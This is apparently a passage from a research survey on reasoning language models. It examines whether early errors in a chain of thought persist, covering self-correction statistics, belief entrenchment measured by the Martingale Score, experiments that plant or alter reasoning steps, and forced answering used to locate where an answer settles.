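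Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had a similar effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of the first candidate by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Training on examples of successful correction didn't teach the small models to correct themselves either. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces with such corrections from 0% to 100%, but the chance that a right candidate would follow a wrong one stayed between about 4% and 6%.

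### Whether later solutions do harm

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, were more pessimistic, concluding that a model's later solutions change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They tested five models on the 2025 AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and excluded cases in which every solution was right. Among the remaining AIME cases for Qwen3-8B, 15.5% went from right to wrong, 5.4% went from wrong to right, and 79.1% stayed wrong. The other four models showed the same imbalance on both tests.

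Kang and colleagues tested the same model on the same AIME problems and found that its accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.8% after the first candidate answer. This increase is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' figures. If 32.1% of first answers are wrong, as Kang and colleagues found, the proportions in *FoE* imply that later solutions lower accuracy by nearly 4 points.

The two studies may be measuring different things. Kang and colleagues scored the model's final answer, while Jiang and colleagues assessed the later solutions in the trace. A model can write a faulty second solution, detect that it conflicts with the first, and still give the first as its final answer. Kang and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect on the final answer in a further test, where they stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found a candidate answer. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points on the 2025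 AIME and by 3.8 points on average over the five sets. Detector errors may explain part of the loss, but the average is close to the 3.5 points that the model gained from reflection when it could finish. Jiang and colleagues report higher accuracy when they discard later solutions, but their method also intervenes in the first solution, so stopping early may not explain the whole gain.

Models may also be able to correct more of their mistakes than they usually do. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that spontaneous changes of approach were rare and did not reliably help. But when the researchers ran the model a second time with a cue to reconsider, accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The same cue added less than half a percentage point on crossword clues.

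### Early wrong answers to factual questions

Further reasoning can expose an error in mathematics because the model can redo the calculation, but a model trying to recall an obscure date has no such check. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them search for information. For most of the models, more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and for some it produced more wrong answers.

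The most detailed analysis covers gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, and measures where each wrong final answer first appeared in the trace. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the average position moved from 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort to 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, whose questions often require several facts, it moved from 68.2% to 26.3%. The wrong answers were also repeated more often at high effort.

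These figures suggest, but don't establish, that the model settles on a wrong answer sooner when it reasons for longer. The positions are relative to the length of the trace, and on SimpleQA the traces grew more than eightfold. If a low-effort trace had 400 tokens, the wrong answer would appear at about token 180. In a trace eight times as long, it would appear 17.2% of the way through, at about token 550, which is later in absolute terms.

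The two averages also cover different questions. The prompt told the model to answer only if it was sure, and 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort. Perhaps the model tends to think of a wrong answer early on these questions. Following the same questions across effort levels would separate this explanation from a change in how the model reasons.

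In one printed trace, a model asked when a researcher received an honour writes "maybe in 2005", then mentions checking his CV, which it cannot do, and ends up "fairly sure". Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that favour an existing belief. Their search experiment suggests that the problem is a lack of new information. With a search tool, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a set of hard browsing questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved its wrong answers. Without the tool, more reasoning left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 points.

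### A test that needs no answer key

The model's growing certainty about 2005 would be suspicious even if nobody knew the right date, because it became more confident in its first guess without finding new evidence. A single case proves little, since the model may have recalled something relevant while reasoning. But if a model's opinions usually grow stronger as it reasons, whatever they are, something is wrong with its reasoning or with how it states its opinions.

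The formal version of this idea is the martingale property. A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. An ideal Bayesian reasoner's beliefs behave the same way. Suppose the reasoner thinks a claim is 60% likely and is about to read a report that is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 40%. The average of the two is still 60%. If the reasoner expected to end up at 70% on average, it should already think the claim is 70% likely. The report can change its belief a lot, but the reasoner can't predict in which direction.

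Write b for the belief before reasoning, as a probability, and Δb for the change in belief. The martingale property is then

E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p between 0 and 1

In words, whatever the starting belief, the average change from it is zero. To test this, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, collect many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + ε

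Here ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. A reasoner with the martingale property has a slope of zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise more than low ones. He and colleagues treat a positive slope as a sign of belief entrenchment, a tendency for reasoning to strengthen the opinion it started from.

For example, suppose a model moves from 0.80 to 0.86 on one question and from 0.30 to 0.26 on another. Both opinions have grown stronger, with changes of +0.06 and −0.04, so the slope is (0.06 + 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.2. Two questions are too few to support a conclusion, and He and colleagues used more than 100 for each set-up.

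The slope can be the same even if high and low opinions don't both grow stronger. If the model had moved from 0.80 to 0.95 and from 0.30 to 0.35, the slope would again be 0.2, but the lower opinion would have moved toward the middle. In that case, the model would mainly have become more inclined to say yes.

### What the Martingale Score found

He and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question that require weighing arguments. The first set came from Metaculus and Polymarket, where people forecast events. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. For the third, the model had to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. The table gives the scores for step-by-step reasoning without a special system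 prompt.

| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All these scores except GPT-4o's on forecasting differ significantly from zero. In two other prompts, the researchers encouraged critical thinking or told the model to argue only for its existing belief. Across the three prompts, 51 of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. The averages were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView.

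These numbers are for a single reasoning step, and small effects can compound over many steps. Suppose each step increases a belief's distance from 50% by a tenth, which corresponds to a slope of 0.1. A model that starts at 60% would reach 76% after ten steps without any new information.

DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, was significantly less entrenched than the others. Debate also reduced entrenchment overall, and most debate scores on forecasting questions were slightly negative or close to zero. The critical-thinking prompt barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with the prompt and 0.075 without it.

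For forecasting, He and colleagues could also compare Martingale Scores with the accuracy of the forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that didn't counts as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero made worse forecasts. On the fitted line for step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one above 0.25. The relationship held when they controlled for the model, the prompt and the reasoning technique. This is still a correlation between set-ups, and a model that reasons badly might do worse on both measures for some other reason. The researchers did not establish the link for paper review,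 which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions.

### Cautious openings and borrowed beliefs

A positive slope can come from overly cautious first estimates as well as from reasoning that favors the model's first opinion. Suppose a model's knowledge supports a probability of 70% on one question and 30% on another, but it first states 60% and 40%, then reasons its way to 70% and 30%. The slope is positive because both estimates move away from 50%. The model still violates the martingale property, but the cause is its cautious first estimates, which the reasoning corrected.

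Known outcomes make it possible to distinguish initial caution from entrenchment. If events first forecast at 60% happen 70% of the time, raising the forecast to 70% improves the expected Brier score from 0.22 to 0.21. If they happen 60% of the time, the same change worsens it from 0.24 to 0.25. He and colleagues found that updates tended slightly toward the truth, so some initial caution is possible. But the more entrenched set-ups made worse forecasts, which suggests that caution isn't the whole explanation. This check isn't possible for ChangeMyView, which has the highest average score, because it has no answer key.

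A second objection is that the score describes GPT-4o's beliefs, because the reasoning models did not state their own probabilities. GPT-4o read each trace and assigned a probability after every step, following instructions to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". It also gave a probability for a blank entry at the start, before considering any of the reasoning. The first "prior" is therefore GPT-4o's opinion of the question, and the later numbers measure how far the trace persuaded GPT-4o.

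Three other language models gave ratings that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and the correlations for two people who rated about 20 problems each were 0.88 and 0.72. This agreement shows that different readers find the same traces persuasive, but not that they recover what the reasoning model would have said if asked. The only three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning add to this concern. They came from paper review with the prompt that told models to argue only for their existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. A judge that distrusts one-sided arguments could produce this pattern.

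Noise in the measured beliefs, however, can't explain the positive scores, because it pushes the slope down. If a model believes a claim at 60% throughout and the second measurement is accurate, the belief seems to fall after a first measurement of 70% and to rise after one of 50%. High measured beliefs fall and low ones rise, so the slope is negative even though the model's belief never changed. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, point out that the original score would therefore label a perfectly rational agent as overreacting. Unless some other bias works in the opposite direction, He and colleagues may have underestimated entrenchment.

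Akke and colleagues corrected for the noise and got the opposite result in a different setting. Five frontier models chose batches of chemical and biological experiments, saw the results and then chose the next batch. The models' corrected scores were negative in every round, so they changed their beliefs too much in response to new data. The largest change came after the first results, which seemed to replace most of what the models had believed before. A judge model again read these beliefs from the traces, but the researchers also inferred beliefs from each model's choice of experiments, and the two measures correlated at 0.76.

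The studies are compatible, because the models He and colleagues tested received no new evidence while they reasoned step by step. A model might hold an opinion more strongly after going over the same material, yet abandon it too quickly when it receives new data. But new information doesn't always have this effect. In the *DERELAB* conversations, GPT-5.1 kept its earlier conclusion after almost every fact that should have overturned it.

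### Beliefs measured before the reasoning starts

Wan and colleagues avoid the problem of borrowed beliefs, because they use the probabilities that the model itself gives when it answers directly. On multiple-choice questions, they measure the strength of its belief by the entropy of these probabilities, P(Aᵢ | Q), scaled by the number of options n:

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ P(Aᵢ | Q) log P(Aᵢ | Q)

H is 1 when all the options are equally likely and approaches 0 when the model is certain. With two options, probabilities of 90% and 10% give an H of 0.47. The researchers applied this measure to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly on common-sense questions.

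To study the stage in which the model writes its reasoning, the researchers focused on Mistral-7B and the CommonsenseQA dataset. When the model's initial belief was strong, it wrote less, explained its preferred answer more and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. Its reasoning also supported its initial answer more often. The researchers averaged the results over groups of questions with similar entropy before calculating the correlations, which reduces noise but also makes the relationship look stronger than it would be for individual questions.

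A strong belief can survive reasoning without bias. Suppose an ideal reasoner meets evidence that is three times as likely if its current answer is wrong as if it is right. If it starts out 90% confident, its confidence falls to 75% and it keeps its answer. If it starts out 60% confident, its confidence falls to 33% and it changes its answer. Confident reasoners should therefore change their minds less often, if their confidence is justified. Better evidence of bias is that Mistral-7B often stayed wrong when it started out confidently wrong. The one-sided explanations also fit confirmation bias better than they fit justified confidence.

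To study how a model answers after reasoning, Wan and colleagues gave each model a chain of thought written by another model. This separates the answering stage from the reasoning stage, because the beliefs of the model reading the chain can't have shaped it. They kept only cases in which the reasoning was complete enough to support an answer and that answer differed from the reading model's initial one. The table shows how often the reading model switched to the answer the reasoning supported.

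| Question set | Writer | Reader | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

The stronger the reader's belief, the less often it followed the reasoning. But the table counts agreement with the reasoning, not correct answers. A reader that is confident because it knows the answer should reject reasoning that leads to a different one. Separate figures for cases where the reasoning was right would show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

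Another comparison suggests that belief affects reasoning partly through the facts a model recalls. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts. Step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 3.5 points when the model had to recall the facts itself, and by 7.4 points when the prompt supplied them. Llama3-8B showed a similar difference, with gains of 2.6 and 5.7 points. These results would fit a tendency to recall facts that suit the initial answer. But OLMo2-7B gained slightly less from step-by-step reasoning when the prompt supplied the facts, and supplied facts could also help by filling gaps in a model's knowledge. All three models wrote a single short chain of thought, and none was a reasoning model trained to question its first approach and try another.

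## Experiments that change or plant an early step

Unaltered traces show that good starts and good answers go together, but not how much damage a particular flaw would do. To measure that, an experimenter takes a trace, keeps the prefix up to a chosen point and discards the rest. They alter the prefix, or write a new one, and insert it after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, a technique known as prefilling. The model then continues as though it had written the text itself. The experimenter samples several continuations and counts how often the final answer is right. They do the same for a control. If p is the control prefix and p′ the altered one, the effect of the alteration is

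P(correct | Q, p) − P(correct | Q, p′)

The measured effect of a wrong opening depends heavily on the control. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time unaided, 95% of the time after a correct opening and 50% of the time after a wrong one. The wrong opening lowers accuracy by 45 points compared with the correct opening, but by only 10 points compared with no opening.

Some early experiments planted good steps instead of bad ones. In *First-Step Advantage*, Jain, Miller and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the start of a solution, up to its first equation, and had small models finish it. On GSM8K, this raised OLMo-7B's accuracy from 13.6% to 37.9% and Mistral-7B's from 40.3% to 49.5%. The problems take only two to eight steps, though, so one equation can be half the solution.

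### A wrong answer at the end of a correct solution

Liao and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy fell sharply when they altered the openings of its reasoning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by about half as much in the same test.

| Model | Accuracy, correct opening | Accuracy, altered opening | Tokens written after correct opening | Tokens written after altered opening |
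|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 94.8% | 28.5% | 946 | 1,120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 7,930 | 8,087 |

The opening was the tidy solution that the model had written for the user after finishing its trace, rather than a natural first step. In one triangle problem, the solution finds a length of 100/13 and adds the numerator and denominator to get 113. The altered version is identical except that it gives 100 + 13 as 103. The researchers then added the word "Alternatively" to prompt the model to continue.

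The error therefore comes early in the new trace but late in the argument. The model is given a nearly complete derivation followed by a wrong answer, and it can either check that answer or accept it. The 7-billion-parameter model seems mostly to have accepted it. It wrote about 1,100 more tokens, whereas Kang and colleagues found that it normally writes about 5,000 before its first candidate answer. Qwen3-8B wrote enough to solve the problem again, which may be why it lost less. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that models reading a chain of thought tend to follow its stated final answer, especially small models.

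The control also makes the drop look larger. In the triangle example, the correct opening still contains 113, so it gives the model the answer. The 66-point difference combines the benefit of seeing the right answer with the harm of seeing a wrong one. A third condition with no opening would separate these two effects.

### Openings that a model wrote on its own

Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark, LaBoR, from first steps that a model had produced naturally. They collected 100 competition problems and had the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write up to eight openings for each, stopping at "Alternatively", which gave 667 openings. They dropped those from which the model could already give the right answer, leaving 495. Then they had that model and a related 14-billion-parameter model continue from each opening, and dropped any from which either model recovered, leaving 301. They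 picked one of these per problem at random, which left 53.

They then tested eight open-weight reasoning models with and without these openings. The largest drop in accuracy was 11.4 percentage points. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved 47.2% of the problems either way. Two models that other developers made by further training a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model dropped 9.4 and 9.5 points, while the original dropped 3.7. There were only 53 problems, so 11.4 points is about six problems and 3.7 is about two, and the ranking of the models could easily change in another run.

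The drops in LaBoR are far smaller than those in the altered-answer test, even though the filter should have made them large by keeping only openings after which two models had failed. One reason is that LaBoR's control is the question alone rather than a correct solution. Another is that the problems are so hard that models often fail even without a bad opening, which leaves less accuracy to lose.

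The third reason is that a natural opening rarely commits the model to an answer. In one LaBoR problem, a point D lies between E and C, and the opening subtracts two lengths that it should have added. The rest of the opening lists some facts about trapezoids and discusses where to place the figure on a grid. A model can continue from there without ever using the wrong length. Another opening mostly describes a colouring problem and suggests treating it as a graph. Annotators found two "mistakes" in it, one of which was that the graph is an unnecessary abstraction. Liao and colleagues classified an opening as wrong if it led to a wrong forced answer, so an opening with no serious error can count as wrong because it is unfinished.

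LaBoR is better evidence of the effect of a poor start in ordinary use, while the altered-answer test better shows what happens when a trace already contains a wrong conclusion. Neither varies the position of the error.

### Longer wrong openings

In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) varied how much of a failed reasoning trace a model continued from. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 attempt the 2024 AIME problems and took the traces that ended in wrong answers. They kept the first 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens of each trace and sampled 16 continuations from each prefix. Accuracy fell as the prefix got longer. They call this "Tunnel Vision" and conclude that a model's first tokens can lock it into a poor line of reasoning. As a remedy, they propose reasoning along several paths in parallel.

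The result could occur even if early tokens had no more influence than later ones, because a longer prefix of a failed trace is more likely to contain the actual mistake. A failed trace may not go wrong at the start, and its first 100 tokens may only restate the problem. Suppose each failed trace contains one mistake, equally likely to fall anywhere in its first 8,000 tokens. The model never recovers from the mistake, but solves the problem 30% of the time from any prefix that doesn't yet contain it. After 100 tokens, about 1% of prefixes contain the mistake and accuracy is just under 30%. After 1,600 tokens, 20% contain it and accuracy is 24%. Accuracy falls as the prefix gets longer, even though a mistake at token 7,000 does as much harm as one at token 100.

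An experiment that included the same model suggests that the amount of wrong text does matter in itself. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps into correct traces for logic problems. They always inserted the first wrong step 30% of the way through, and the model wrote a paragraph of its own before each further one. The table gives final-answer accuracy for five of the nine models.

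| Model | One wrong step | Three wrong steps | Five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B version | 63.4% | 48.4% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 94.2% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 98.4% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B Qwen version | 98.9% | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The smallest model scored 18 points lower with five wrong steps than with one, although the first error came no earlier. QwQ-32B's score hardly changed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues used is therefore unusually easy to mislead, and their curve may be much steeper than a stronger model's would be.

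Early commitment could still explain part of that curve. Comparing prefixes of equal length, some with the mistake near the start and others with it near the end, would be one way to check. Prefixes of the same lengths from successful traces would also help, by showing how accuracy changes when the model simply has more text to continue from.

### Altered results at the ends of steps

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found in *Process or Result?* that correct working often doesn't protect a model from a wrong figure placed after it, which suggests that early text doesn't always have the most influence. They took correct reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and altered digits in the results at the ends of its calculations, without changing the steps that led to them. They call the resulting failure "Compromising Thought".

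In one case, the model had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 to get 159,973,388,714,262. The researchers changed one digit of the product, turning 388 into 389. Given the altered reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a new step-by-step addition. Its last line added 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180, which gives the original product, but the model wrote the altered one.

Cui and colleagues tested models on word problems with one altered digit, scoring each model from 0.5 if it ignored the altered digit to 1 if it adopted it. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. When told that the earlier thinking was wrong and that they should ignore it, Kimi and Doubao still scored 1.00, and DeepSeek-R1 dropped only to 0.83. The models resisted larger alterations more easily. One model caught a difference of $3,000 in a total of about $1.15 billion.

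These scores come from six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 stopped without answering three of them. The warning seemed to make o3-mini worse, raising its score from 0.50 to 0.75, but this may be noise. The researchers pasted the altered text into the user's message under the words "Below is your previous thought" instead of prefilling it. A model may rely on figures because they came from a user, so the results don't directly apply to a model's own trace.

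Still, these results are hard to explain by primacy, the tendency for earlier material to have more influence. They point toward recency, the opposite tendency, because the altered figure comes after the working that contradicts it. But the figure is also the stated result of that working, and a model might give more weight to stated results wherever they appear. A version of the experiment that puts the result before the working would distinguish the two explanations.

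Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, claim more generally that later errors do more harm than early ones. They altered numbers in Qwen2.5-7B's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and had the model continue. In four-step solutions, accuracy fell by 14.6 points after an error in step 2, by 29.6 after one in step 3 and by 51.7 after one in step 4. They suggest that the model corrects itself after early errors, but by later steps is committed to its line of reasoning.

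The last figure has a simpler explanation. The fourth step of a four-step solution produces the answer, so an error there makes the answer wrong and leaves no later step to correct it. Comparing steps 2 and 3 avoids this problem, but an appendix to the same paper reports drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for numerical errors at steps 2, 3 and 4, and describes them as relatively uniform. Because the two sets of figures conflict, the paper offers little support for a gradual increase. Qwen2.5-7B is also not a reasoning model, and its solutions are only a few lines long.

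The altered-answer test in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, by Liao and colleagues, fits this pattern better than the paper's title suggests. The planted "first step" ends with a final answer, much like step 4 of 4 in the other experiment. In both, the large drop follows a wrong conclusion that little prompts the model to revisit.

### Similar insertions at five points in a trace

The main experiment by von Recum and colleagues came closest to testing position itself. They used 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all nine models had solved. They cut each model's own correct trace at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and changed what came just before the cut. The change could be a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters or a correct step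 from another model. In a seventh version, they paraphrased everything before the cut. Each model then continued the trace eight times and counted as robust on a problem if at least five continuations were right.

Von Recum and colleagues found that the models usually recovered, and that larger models generally recovered more often. Insertions near the start did more damage than later ones, but Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite.

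But the amount of work left also changes between these cuts. After a cut at 10%, the model has to redo nine-tenths of the work and has many chances to make a new mistake. At 90%, the prefix probably contains the right answer already, because the models in the study by Kang and colleagues produced their first candidate answer after 59% to 85% of their tokens. Robustness was also similar for harmless and misleading insertions, so the amount of work left may account for much of the position effect. Researchers could measure how much by sampling new continuations from the unaltered prefix at each cut.

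In a further test on the logic problems, the researchers added "Wait" after each insertion to encourage the model to reconsider. When the insertion was the start of unrelated reasoning, this improved robustness by 20.5 points at the 10% mark and by 6.7 points at the 90% mark. When the insertion was a wrong step, it helped by less than one point at every position. This suggests that some of the early damage came from models going off topic rather than building on a false premise.

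The researchers also had one model continue another model's trace, again after an insertion at the 30% mark. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued a trace from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and on 99.3% when it continued its own. The small model was robust on 67.1% with QwQ-32B's trace and 65.3% with its own. Robustness therefore depended far more on which model finished the trace than on which began it. The small models that Jain and colleagues tested gained much more from a good start, but they often could not solve the problems alone. In this experiment, every model had already solved every problem, so the results may understate how much a start matters near the limit of a model's ability.

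### Whether planted text is a fair test

The main objection to all these experiments is that a planted step is not one the model would have written at that point. If the model responds differently to such steps than to its own, its recovery from a planted error may be weak evidence of how well it recovers from its own errors.

Changing only the style of the reasoning can lower accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, and a judge model found 92% to 98% of a sample of paraphrases equivalent to the originals. Of the seven changes tested, paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. Normally, about 15% of sentences in a trace expressed doubt about earlier reasoning. The paraphrases removed most of these, and the models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Part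 of the drop that Liao and colleagues found in the altered-answer test may also come from style rather than the wrong number, because a finished solution written for a user contains less hesitation than a working trace.

Models are poor at reporting such edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four large open-weight reasoning models a set of traces, half of them edited, and asked whether each trace had been changed. The models did no better than chance without a warning that edits were possible, and only modestly better with one. Even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly above chance. The models were also no better at detecting edits to their own traces than to those of other models.

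In another test, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of edit to look for and asked where it was. On one set of exam questions, the models found a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time, but an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. None of the edits introduced a calculation error, so the study doesn't directly measure whether models would recognise the planted mistakes in the experiments above.

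A model that can't report an edit may still respond to it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token probabilities, which is lower when the model is more certain. Chat models had lower entropy when continuing their own text than when continuing other models' text. Planted openings could also raise entropy. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of any food and began its answer with "Haggis is", entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the prompt had asked about haggis.

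That model could also often report a planted opening when asked, but it used a different internal mechanism to do this. A failure to report an edit is therefore not evidence that the edit had no effect. G. and Lindsey warn that a model's behaviour after a prefill differs from its natural behaviour. They tested non-reasoning models on simple prompts, so it is unknown how large this problem is for long traces. The difference between a model's own text and other text was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size, so the problem is less worrying for the smallest models in these experiments.

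The bias could run in either direction. Text the model didn't write may make it less certain and more likely to check, so that it recovers from a planted error more easily than from its own. Confident text may have the opposite effect. The objection also applies to some studies more than others. It hardly affects Wen and colleagues' result, because they used prefixes that the same model had written, word for word. The LaBoR openings came from one small model and were foreign to the others. Liao and colleagues used a model's own words in the altered-answer test, but changed a number and moved a final solution to a place where the model would normally be thinking.

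### How to isolate position

To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter would insert the same error early, midway and late, and keep everything else the same. None of these studies quite does this. Von Recum and colleagues had a model write a new wrong step to suit each point in the trace, so the errors differed in content as well as position. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the latest error was the answer itself.

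Suppose a trace works out the prices of nine items on separate, independent lines before adding them up. The experimenter changes one price from 40 to 70 and puts that line first, fifth or ninth. The model always resumes after the ninth line, so it has the same addition left to do and only the order of the preceding lines differs. If it uses the false price and adds correctly, its total is 30 too high in every case. The control puts the correct price in the same three positions. A difference in how often the error carries into the total would then show that position affects how the model reads the prefix.

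This version wouldn't show how an early error affects later steps, because the experimenter has already written them. Measuring that requires having the model resume immediately after the false line and work out the remaining prices itself. An early error could then do more harm because it influences more steps, or less because the model has more chances to catch it. Comparing the two versions would separate the effect of an error's position from the effect of what the model writes after it.

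Problems with independent lines are easy to construct, but in most competition mathematics the steps depend on each other. For such problems, an experimenter could place errors before and after the commitment boundary, the point where the answer settles, instead of at fixed fractions of the trace. The halfway point may come before that boundary in one trace and long after it in another.

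## Experiments that cut reasoning short to find when the answer is settled

Experimenters must find the point where an answer settles before they can place an error on either side of it. One way to find it is forced answering, which cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately. According to *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers have used this method since 2023 to test whether models rely on their written reasoning.

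### How forced answering works

Scalena and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Let the model write a complete trace and split it into n sentences.
2. For every i from 0 to n, keep the first i sentences and discard the rest. At i = 0, the model has no reasoning to read.
3. Add the marker that ends the model's reasoning, then an answer prompt such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
4. Record the model's most probable answer and its probability.
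5. Compare this answer with the one that follows the full trace.

Write pᵢ for the probability of the trace's final answer after i sentences. The commitment boundary, i*, is the sentence that brings the largest rise:

i* = the value of i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In an invented example, two adults and three children buy tickets at $12 per adult and $7 per child, get a 20% discount and pay with a $50 note. The question is how much change they receive.

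| i | Sentence just added | Forced answer | Its probability | Probability of 14 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| 1 | The adults cost $24. | 5 | 0.45 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| 2 | The children cost $21, which makes $45. | 5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| 3 | So the change is $5. | 5 | 0.80 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 4 | Wait, the discount brings the price down to $36. | 14 | 0.88 | 0.88 | +0.73 |
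| 5 | The change is $14. | 14 | 0.97 | 0.97 | +0.09 |
| 6 | Check: 36 + 14 = 50. | 14 | 0.98 | 0.98 | +0.01 |

The boundary is sentence 4, two-thirds of the way through. The model hasn't written 14 yet, but it only has to subtract 36 from 50, which it can do without writing anything down. The earlier answer of 5 is a mid-guess, a confident forced answer that the model later abandons. Scalena and colleagues count a forced answer as confident if its probability is above the midpoint between p₀ and pₙ, here 0.54.

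The main text of their paper defines pᵢ as the probability of whichever answer is most likely, while an appendix defines it as the probability of the final answer, as in the table. In the example, the main text's definition would put the boundary at sentence 2, where the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The appendix's definition fits their results better, because the prefix up to the boundary reproduced the final answer in every trace they kept for a follow-up test.

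Both versions look only at the first token of the answer, which can be the same for different answers, such as 49 and 420. The researchers discarded traces with this problem, which made up about 9% of the total but 57% of one model's traces on the 2025 AIME.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) uses a different stopping point, the shortest prefix of the reasoning after which the model answers correctly when forced to answer, and treats the later steps as redundant. The answer may not have settled by that point, because the model could still switch to a wrong one if it kept reasoning.

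### The commitment boundary in three models

Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on the MATH-500 problems, the largest rise in probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Every trace has a largest rise, even if the probability climbs steadily, so a ratio near 1 would have meant that the boundary was just the largest of many similar steps.

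Where the boundary fell depended more on the model than on the type of problem. Gemma reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, the probability stayed above the midpoint in every trace. The models began sentences with words like "wait" and "but" about as often as before, so these words are not a reliable sign that the answer is still unsettled.

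For gpt-oss-20b, the boundary comes earlier than the first written answer, which Kang and colleagues found appeared after about 79% of the tokens. The two studies used different problems, but the difference makes sense because, as in the ticket example, a model can be ready to give an answer before writing it in its trace.

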